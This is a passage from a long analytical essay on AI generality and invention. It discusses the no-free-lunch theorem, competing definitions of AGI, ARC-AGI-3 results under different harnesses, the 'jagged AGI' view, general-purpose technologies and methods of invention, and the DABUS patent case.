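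A roofer who started with the thin glaze would do worse here than the 11/7 she could expect if all seven arrangements were equally likely. Wolpert and Macready make the same point more generally, arguing that structure in a problem doesn't justify any particular search method unless whoever chooses the method knows what the structure is. A learner must therefore either start with the right assumptions or learn them from earlier problems.

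### Structure in the world

If all eight arrangements were equally likely, we would learn nothing about the other two boxes by opening one. Real glazes are more predictable, because a slightly thicker glaze usually behaves much like the one before it. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem no longer applies under even a weak restriction of this sort, such as requiring that neighbouring options always differ in value by less than the highest and lowest values do.

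They also calculate how rare the theorem's condition is. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements are closed under permutation. With four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 are. We can't tell from these counts which sets people meet in practice, so I find the argument from neighbouring options more persuasive.

Real-world problems also share structure. Someone who has learned that water expands when it freezes can use that fact when designing roof tiles, water pipes and road surfaces. A broadly able learner is possible because what it learns from one problem is often true of the next.

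A simple problem can still be hard to search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the equal weights in the theorem with weights like Legg and Hutter's. Some methods then beat others, but the advantage is limited. For every method, the expected number of checks needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options.

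The difficulty comes from needle-in-a-haystack problems, such as opening a combination lock with a million settings. The lock is simple to describe, because it takes only about 20 bits to specify the right setting. But each failed try rules out only one setting, so finding the right one takes about 500,000 tries on average. Everitt and his co-authors caution that the growth could be so slow that it matters mainly in theory. Still, the lock shows that a searcher benefits from more informative failures, such as a tile that cracks after three winters instead of one.

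### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

If every finite learner depends on structure, people may be specialists too. Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving his AI research post at Meta, argued this in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he told the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

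Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that the no free lunch theorem means any practical system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to be approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory.

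Hassabis also used the chess example to make the opposite point. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied in their February 2026 paper. They define universal intelligence, following Legg and Hutter, as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny confusing the two, because they think people are capable of neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind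 spots. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

Their objection to the Turing-machine argument seems sound, because a system that can run the right program may not be able to find it. With enough extra memory, a 1980s home computer could also run any program, including one that beats Carlsen, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

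The argument from an infinitesimal fraction is also weak, because nearly all possible problems are close to patternless, as if someone had chosen their answers by tossing a coin. No learner can do better than chance on those. Every finite system fails at them, so failing at them doesn't make people specialists in any informative sense. Chess is better evidence that people are specialists, because it has structure that machines exploit in ways people can't.

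On the other hand, people built those machines. Hassabis's remark about invention points to a kind of breadth that a chess rating doesn't measure. Someone who can't solve a problem directly may be able to invent a device that can. Goldfeder and colleagues answer his Turing-machine argument but not this one. It suggests that an inventor can solve many more problems than its own skills alone would allow, but it doesn't prove that human intelligence is general, since people see only the inventions they managed to make, not those that were beyond them.

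### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, but object to calling it general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

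They think a good definition of the goal has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the existing ones fall short. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can be strong in all computable environments. They call Hassabis's inconsistent because a definition limited to human cognitive tasks isn't general, and OpenAI's impossible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. The criticism of Legg and Hutter seems too harsh, since their formula gives partial credit and doesn't set a pass mark.

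The disagreement over whether people are "general" is mostly about words. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. Neither side asks for a machine that solves every computable problem. SAI is more demanding than Google DeepMind's description of AGI, which covers only most cognitive tasks. A single system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would, given time to learn, count as AGI under most definitions.

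Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that their argument is only semantic. They reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, because the belief that human intelligence is general has led researchers to try to imitate people. They have a point, since a machine that only matched people couldn't do the many valuable tasks that people can't.

The disagreement about what to build is more substantive. Goldfeder and colleagues favour building strong specialist systems and combining them where necessary. They expect a system that must both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry to do worse on proteins than a protein specialist. One reason is that limited energy or computing power goes further on fewer tasks. Another is "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a system worse at another because the two compete for the same parts of the network.

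Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no method is best when all problems are equally likely. Real problems aren't equally likely, so the theorem can't settle this question. When tasks share structure, learning one can help with another, as they accept. They also allow that a broad system might keep up with specialists if it sends each task to a specialised part of itself. That exception makes their claim hard to refute, because any successful broad model could be described as a collection of specialists. A fair test would compare the protein predictions of two systems with the same computing budget, one trained only on proteins and the other on proteins and much else. They cite AlphaFold's success as a specialist, but that isn't such a comparison.

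The two sides also differ over language models. Hassabis counts foundation models among his general systems, while LeCun told the podcast that breaking the world into tokens, the small units that language models process, won't lead to human-level AI. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend world models that predict how a situation will develop, which lets a system plan. They want these models to predict a compact summary of the situation instead of every word or pixel.

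Goldfeder and colleagues' main technical complaint is that a language model's errors build up because each word it produces depends on the ones before. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, which doesn't hold for a model that can run its own code, see that it fails and try again. They also say that SAI doesn't require a particular architecture, so someone could accept their goal and pursue it with language models.

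Testers would still have to choose the tasks under the new goal. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI to tasks that have "utility" and leave others to define the term. They need some such restriction because, if every possible task counted equally, no learner would perform better overall than any other.

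## Are today's AI systems narrow or general?

The leading AI systems of 2026 aren't narrow, because one model can do many unrelated jobs without separate training for each. People disagree about whether such a model is general enough to be an AGI. Testing what the models can do can settle part of that disagreement. The rest is about which human abilities a system needs to count as general.

### Ten human abilities

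Psychologists measure human intelligence with sets of short tests, such as repeating a list of words or mentally rotating a shape. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts such tests for AI. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from over a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

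The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system needs 100% to count as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 27% to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, its successor from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
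| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
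| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but it still scored zero for storing long-term memories. The ten separate scores are more useful than their total, which doesn't show this gap. A later model that still scored zero for memory storage but got full marks for everything else would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Yet anyone who used it to look after a roof would have to tell it every morning which tiles had cracked and which repairs had failed.

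Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, so hearing counts as much as reasoning, although inventors can usually manage without hearing. A deaf engineer would score below 100% no matter how many machines she had invented. The score therefore measures how closely a system matches a typical educated adult, and some differences from that adult could hardly affect what the system can invent.

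The best models of 2026 would probably score well above 57%, though nobody appears to have published their scores. One of GPT-5's smaller gaps was in adaptation, a part of reasoning on which it scored zero. Psychologists test adaptation by having people sort cards by an unstated rule, telling them only whether each choice was right. A newer benchmark provides a much harder test by turning that kind of problem into whole games.

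### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games as the successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. At the release in March 2026, the best-performing AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

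ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation behind the benchmark set its human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve all of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI that finishes a level after many wasted actions therefore scores lower than one that finishes with fewer actions.

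This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, with actions as a proxy for experience. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The scores stayed near zero at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

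Astra did well by turning each game into a short set of rules. As it played, it wrote notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what it still had to do. ARC Prize also examined runs in which Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

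### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra has a second score on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists a harness's main jobs as assembling the prompt, giving the model access to tools, managing its memory and recovering from errors.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model selects notes to carry forward and loses the rest of its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and compacts long conversations so the model can still use them.

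Suppose a roofer needs several visits to trace a leak and loses her memory after each one. She could read in her notebook that the chimney was sound, but if she hadn't written down how she knew, she might check it again. The Provider Adapter is like letting her keep her train of thought as well as the notebook.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it should do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
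|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, even the lowest setting beat the best Standard result by 34 points. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% Standard run. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it had less to work out again.

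The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to a comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. But the headline is wrong to credit the harness alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving Sol retained reasoning and compaction too, and according to The Decoder, Sol then reached only 38.3%. The comparison with Astra is rough because OpenAI ran that test itself outside the official set-up, but the large gap suggests that much of the improvement came from the model.

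What the harness contributes also matters. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had written a strategy for one game into the software, and it didn't transfer. Retained reasoning contains no strategy for any game, so it would be just as useful for tracing a leak.

The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

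Results from December 2026 show the same gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, so the gap isn't limited to OpenAI's software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

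With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By this measure, Astra learns the games at least as efficiently as people do, although the measure counts only actions, not the thinking between them.

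*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as the likely start of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more careful. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a remark in which he expected people to look back and date AGI to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model".

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are much simpler than the world. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal to find. Repairing a roof is less predictable, because a tile may survive one winter and crack in the next. The goal may also change, because the owner may do better to replace the whole roof than to find the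 perfect tile.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system is broad. ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems built specifically for the benchmark, and Faisal reports that the ARC-AGI-3 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The contest has its own rules, so that score isn't comparable with Astra's. But a system designed for these games can do well at them without being able to explain a tax rule. Astra's score is better evidence of generality because Astra can do so much else. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the games don't test.

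ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The designers of the best-known test of general learning evidently think a system can pass it without being very inventive.

### The argument that AGI already exists

In early 2026, before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that language models were already AGI by reasonable standards. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. Johnson explains their reasoning in an article for the university.

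Chen and his co-authors require a general intelligence to have breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They also require depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They say it doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human mind does or surpass people. No person is perfect or masters every subject, and we still call people intelligent.

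Chen and his co-authors judge the models by increasingly demanding evidence, as they think people judge one another. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. In 2025, another group at the university ran a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by text, and found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the leading models had met the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any people meet it.

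This makes their standard much lower than Hassabis's, and an AGI that met it wouldn't have to be an inventor.

They also answer several objections. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories. The models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Some critics say the models only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems. That objection looked strong in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50% on games that ordinary people could solve. It is much weaker after Astra's results, unless a game with unknown rules counts as a familiar pattern.

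Chollet's argument about chess also applies to olympiad medals, and it suggests a better reply. A model may have trained on more olympiad problems than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a medal is weaker evidence of what else it could learn than the same medal would be for a person. On this view, Chen and his co-authors can't simply use the evidence that works for people. Their conclusion may now be right anyway, because ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the evidence about learning that the medals lack.

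Memory is another difficulty. Hawking couldn't move, but he could learn something and build on it for years. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability. This doesn't seem to rule out general intelligence, since someone with severe amnesia may still reason well about many subjects, and few people would say that such a person has no general intelligence. It is a bigger problem for invention, because an inventor who forgot each failed tile would keep making the same ones.

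### A jagged profile

Another view is that the leading models are general but uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. The most familiar phrase for this position, "jagged AGI", comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. According to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mollick used it to describe Claude Fable 5.2, which he also called "almost" AGI.

GPT-6 Astra can solve almost every game in ARC-AGI-3, but it scored only 29.8% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that figure and a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, so one new version closed much of the gap in robotics.

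Performance can also vary between attempts at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* cites OpenAI's results on a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and failed at least once on each of the others.

Anthropic concluded from its own testing, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and doing computations but a poor judge of novelty, because it overestimates how new a minor variation is. This is the most relevant weakness for an inventor, who could spend years on a product that somebody already sells. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Of the 32 participants who used it on difficult scientific tasks, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, but graders have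 not given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

People have uneven abilities too. Measured against a machine, a person who can fold a shirt but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers would look just as uneven. LeCun makes a similar point about human chess. The unevenness of current models matters in practice because people's experience of one another doesn't help them guess where a model will fail.

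### What the different positions predict

These views are easy to mistake for a quarrel about a word, but they lead to different expectations.

If Chen and his co-authors are right, a model that fails at a new job should usually need only what a capable person might need, such as better tools, instructions or notes, rather than a new kind of model. Retained reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 fits this expectation, since it improved the score without teaching the model anything about the games. Their position is hard to refute, though, because they can excuse many failures by pointing to people who would also fail.

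If "jagged AGI" is the better description, a model's success in one field should remain a poor predictor of its success in another, even as average performance rises. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers could check whether the same is true of models across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. If the gaps keep closing as quickly as the one in robotics did, the jaggedness will have been temporary.

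Others think the models still lack something essential. The leading candidate is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience and retain what it learns. If that is what's missing, a model's failures should depend less on the subject than on how much it has to learn on the job. A model might do good work on its first day as a roofing adviser and be no better after a year. Training it on more text beforehand wouldn't help much, but a method that let it retain its experience would improve its work in many fields at once. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because a model only has to remember what it learns until the end of a single game. If saved notes are enough for a year's work, human-like continual learning isn't essential.

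In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepts that very powerful AI is coming but isn't convinced that AGI is well defined. He sees "a continuum rather than a discrete point". If he is right, no single model should separate the time before AGI from the time after it, and people should keep naming different models, as they have so far. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived in 2023, Chen and his co-authors made their case in early 2026, Brockman named Astra in September, and Mollick was still saying "almost" about a later model.

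Differences in definition would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that Cowen is right. A sudden jump in ability across many kinds of work would be evidence against his view. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped suddenly, but only on one kind of task, and a steady rise in general ability can look abrupt on a test that a system fails until it can infer the rules.

For now, the evidence best fits the description "general but jagged", but it doesn't settle whether the lack of lasting memory is just another gap or a fundamental limitation. For invention, that question matters more than the label. A jagged system could invent things in the fields where it is strong, but a system that can't build on its own experience would need people to carry any long project from one attempt to the next.

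## How does an inventor differ from a tool for inventing?

People have always had to carry an invention from one attempt to the next, whatever tools they used. Glass lenses in spectacles helped people with poor eyesight. In microscopes and telescopes, they opened up fields of research, and many later inventions depended on what people saw through them. A microscope therefore leads to other inventions, but nobody would call it an inventor.

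Someone using a microscope still has to decide what to look at, work out what they are seeing and turn that knowledge into something useful. An AGI could do all of that itself.

### Methods of invention

In *The Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century. He meant a new approach to technical change, not a machine. Writing had taken about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred, but in the nineteenth century people began to pursue technical change deliberately and to expect more of it.

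Whitehead's explanation was that people had learned how to get from a scientific idea to a working product. This takes a long period of imaginative design, in which someone has to overcome one difficulty after another, so he thought it a great mistake to treat the idea as the invention itself. He credited German technical schools and universities with making a profession of this work, so that progress no longer had to wait for an occasional genius. The method of invention he described consisted largely of trained people and their working habits.

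In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Griliches (1957) applied the phrase more specifically to the breeding of hybrid corn. Corn in an ordinary field pollinates freely, but breeders of hybrid corn control the mating because a cross between unlike parents can grow more vigorously than either parent. In the "double cross", which dates from about 1918, they cross four inbred lines in two pairs, then cross the offspring of one pair with the offspring of the other. Hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn.

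No single hybrid suited the whole United States, since the growing season gets longer towards the south and the Southeast had more trouble with insects and disease. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, stressed that breeders had to develop good hybrids separately for each locality. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948. The South lagged partly because seed companies went first where they expected the most profit, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

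The hybrid method gave breeders a way to produce promising plants but, as Evenson and Kislev (2005) point out, did not by itself lead to usable varieties. Breeders still had to choose a locality, pick the parent lines, grow the offspring and decide which to keep, then do it all again for the next state.

### General-purpose technologies

Electricity also led to many inventions, but in a different way. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in the industries that use it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, explain that much of the benefit comes from users' own inventions. A factory owner could save some energy by replacing a steam engine with electric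 motors, but the larger gains came from reorganising the factory.

Economists call this extra work "co-invention", and it can go badly. Agrawal and his co-authors cite a study of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, hospitals with few health-IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and had gained little benefit.

A general-purpose technology gives people something new to build with, while a method of invention gives them a new way to find out what to build. Electric power made the household refrigerator possible, but people still had to work out how to design one. The double cross was a method breeders could use to look for better corn, but it didn't help anyone design refrigerators.

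### Deep learning as both

A technology can be both, and Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, a chapter they first circulated in 2018, argue that deep learning may be. Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have many layers. They compare it with other technologies as follows:

| | Useful in few fields | Useful in many fields |
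|---|---|---|
| Doesn't change how people invent | Factory robots | Robots that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars |
| Changes how people invent | Software for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

They reason that much research is a search in which every try takes skilled labour. A chemist looking for a drug may have to make and test thousands of molecules. A network that predicts which ones will work lets her skip most of the failures, and someone looking for a pesticide can use the same approach. The company Atomwise was already doing both, although no drug found this way had yet reached the market.

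To see whether deep learning was spreading as they expected, Cockburn and his co-authors collected 95,840 papers on AI from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014. They used keywords to sort them into learning, robotics and symbolic systems (the tradition that includes the General Problem Solver). By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of new AI papers were outside computer science. Papers that applied learning to other fields had more than doubled in seven years and made up just under half of all AI papers.

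The number of learning papers grew unevenly across fields. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, it rose from 271 to 970 in neuroscience and from 231 to 516 in medicine, but fell from 417 to 414 in mathematics. Learning accounted for 28% of the patents, behind robotics at about 40%, even though it led in papers. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that patents may lag behind papers.

These figures support only half of their argument, that deep learning spread to many fields as a general-purpose technology should. They don't show that it changed how people invent. A neuroscientist who publishes a paper using a neural network may have invented nothing, or may have invented something no faster than before. Better evidence would be, for example, the number of working drugs per million dollars of research, with and without the networks. Cockburn and his co-authors are careful about this and claim direct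 evidence for "at least one" of their hypotheses.

The sorting was also rough. Their keyword list puts "computer vision" under robotics, although image recognition was one of deep learning's best-known early successes. It also puts "Logic Theorist", an early symbolic program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, under learning. They dropped papers that combined fields, which probably excluded some papers on deep learning for images. The overall trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

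The economist Matthew Mitchell raised a different doubt in a comment published with the chapter. He wasn't sure whether AI was a technology for innovation or a very efficient method of imitation, because machine learning finds what already works and exploits it. Plastic moulds had been useful for both, since they allowed new designs and made it easier to copy other people's. His doubt seems weaker when the result can be checked. If a network trained on known drugs picks out a molecule that nobody has made, and the molecule cures people, it is a new drug however imitative the network was.

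### Generative AI as a research tool

Cockburn and his co-authors wrote about networks that usually did one job each. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, includes today's models that can do many jobs. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that generative AI, too, is probably both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention.

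AI might make research more efficient in four ways. It can improve observation by filling in the damaged parts of a telescope image, and analysis by measuring the sentiment in huge collections of text. It can help with communication by drafting a grant application, although it is unclear whether this saves time once someone has checked the draft. It can also change how people organise research, because a detailed simulation of a factory or a patient may let a team manage with fewer facilities.

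Their evidence that this is happening is mostly indirect. Scientists account for a larger share of requests to Anthropic's Claude than of employment. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI near a word such as "research" or "discover" in their conference calls. US patents related to AI also rose by about 50%.

The patents are the weakest of these indicators. Most of that rise came in 2018 and 2019, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A patent on AI also shows that somebody invented something in AI, not that AI helped invent it. The same caution applies to the headline figure in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026).

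Baily and colleagues describe the evidence as "suggestive", which seems about right. They also give reasons for caution. Computing costs were already falling steadily by the end of the 1940s, but the resulting surge in productivity came about fifty years later. Researchers also disagree about whether generative models learn how the world works or just learn useful shortcuts. This matters for science because stating a law of nature requires some model of the structure behind it.

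Even if generative AI speeds up research a great deal, that wouldn't make it an inventor. The double cross sped up corn breeding without replacing the breeders. Splitting inventing into steps helps show what replacing an inventor would involve.

### The steps of inventing a vaccine

Many vaccines spoil if they get warm, which is a problem for clinics without reliable electricity. One reason is that heat can make a protein lose its shape, and the immune system recognises a protein largely by its shape. Imagine that someone wants to invent a version of such a vaccine that needs no refrigeration. The work has five steps:

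1. Choosing the problem. Somebody notices that vaccinated people are still falling ill, suspects that the doses got warm on the way, and decides that a tougher vaccine would be a better answer than better cool boxes.
2. Conceiving a solution. One idea is to change a few of the protein's building blocks so that it holds together more tightly. Another is to dry the vaccine into a powder.
3. Testing. The team makes the new vaccine, keeps it at 40 °C for some months and checks whether it still produces immunity, in animals and then in people.
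4. Revising. Perhaps the new protein survives the heat, but the immunity it produces no longer works against the real virus. The team has to find out which change is to blame and try another.
5. Making it work in use. A factory has to produce the vaccine by the million, and nurses have to be able to give it. A powder that they must mix with sterile water is little help in a clinic that has none.

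Inventors go back and forth between these steps. The table shows what three kinds of AI could contribute to each step. AlphaFold is the protein-shape predictor described earlier. The assistant is a language model that answers a scientist's questions, and the AGI is a hypothetical system that matches skilled people at all the thinking these steps require.

| Step | AlphaFold | Language-model assistant | Full AGI |
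|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Nothing | Compares possible problems when asked | Finds a problem worth solving, or accepts one from people |
| Conceiving a solution | Predicts the shape of a protein that someone else proposes | Proposes changes to the protein or other approaches | Devises an approach and decides to pursue it |
| Testing | Gives an early warning if the predicted shape looks wrong | Drafts the test plan and analyses the results | Plans the tests and directs the people or robots who carry them out |
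| Revising | Predicts the shape of the next version | Suggests why a version failed | Works out why it failed and changes the design or the goal |
| Making it work in use | Nothing | Drafts instructions and answers questions about production | Plans production, follows how the vaccine performs and deals with new problems |

AlphaFold's contribution is valuable because finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take a long time, but it is narrow. AlphaFold doesn't predict the temperature at which that shape will fall apart, so the scientist would still need another method to judge whether a design can withstand the heat.

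The assistant can contribute at every step, so its column has no gaps. It is still a tool in this example because the scientist decides when to use it and what to do with the answer.

### Who carries the work between steps?

Suppose the new vaccine passes its tests, but people in one district keep falling ill. AlphaFold can't help, because it will predict the same shape for the same protein whatever happened in the district. A scientist could describe the failure to the assistant and get a sensible list of causes. But she has to hear about the illnesses first, choose which cause to investigate, arrange for someone to visit the clinics, and then tell the assistant what they found. If the assistant has no lasting memory, she may also have to explain the whole project again.

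An AGI could do this part of the job by watching for reports of illness, noticing that one district was unusual and asking a nurse there to check how the clinic stored its doses. The nurse might find that the doses had frozen at the back of an old refrigerator. A vaccine that survives heat would then be the wrong invention for this district, and the AGI would have to go back to the first step and choose a different problem.

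A tool for inventing performs a step when somebody gives it the right input, while an inventor uses the result of one step to decide what to do next, including when to give up on an idea.

This makes the difference a matter of degree. An AI agent that writes software can do the middle three steps by itself, much as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze game, because it can test the software on the same computer. With a vaccine, it has to wait for someone in a laboratory to report the results. The same system may therefore be close to an inventor of software but still a tool for inventing vaccines.

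An inventor doesn't have to carry out every step of an invention. If a company tells a chemist to make a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, and she works out how, most people would say she invented it even though her manager chose the problem and a factory made the doses. By the same standard, a machine that worked on problems chosen by people could be an inventor. It would have less claim to being one if it produced a thousand designs and a person had to pick out the only good one.

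Recognising what a result is good for can be the hardest part of inventing. Cockburn and colleagues imagine a deep-learning system that quickly finds the double-helix structure of DNA in X-ray data. They think a person with a broad knowledge of biology would probably still be needed to notice that the structure suggests how living things pass on their traits. They were writing about systems that had no information beyond their own data. A current language model can explain the link between DNA and heredity, but only because its training text already contains it, so a fair test would need a structure whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

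### DABUS and the patent offices

Patent law tests this distinction because an application has to name the inventor. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler claims that his AI system DABUS conceived at least two products by itself. One is a food container whose fractal surface helps with insulation and stacking, and the other is a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on them and named DABUS as the sole inventor. He argued that naming himself would have been a false statement.

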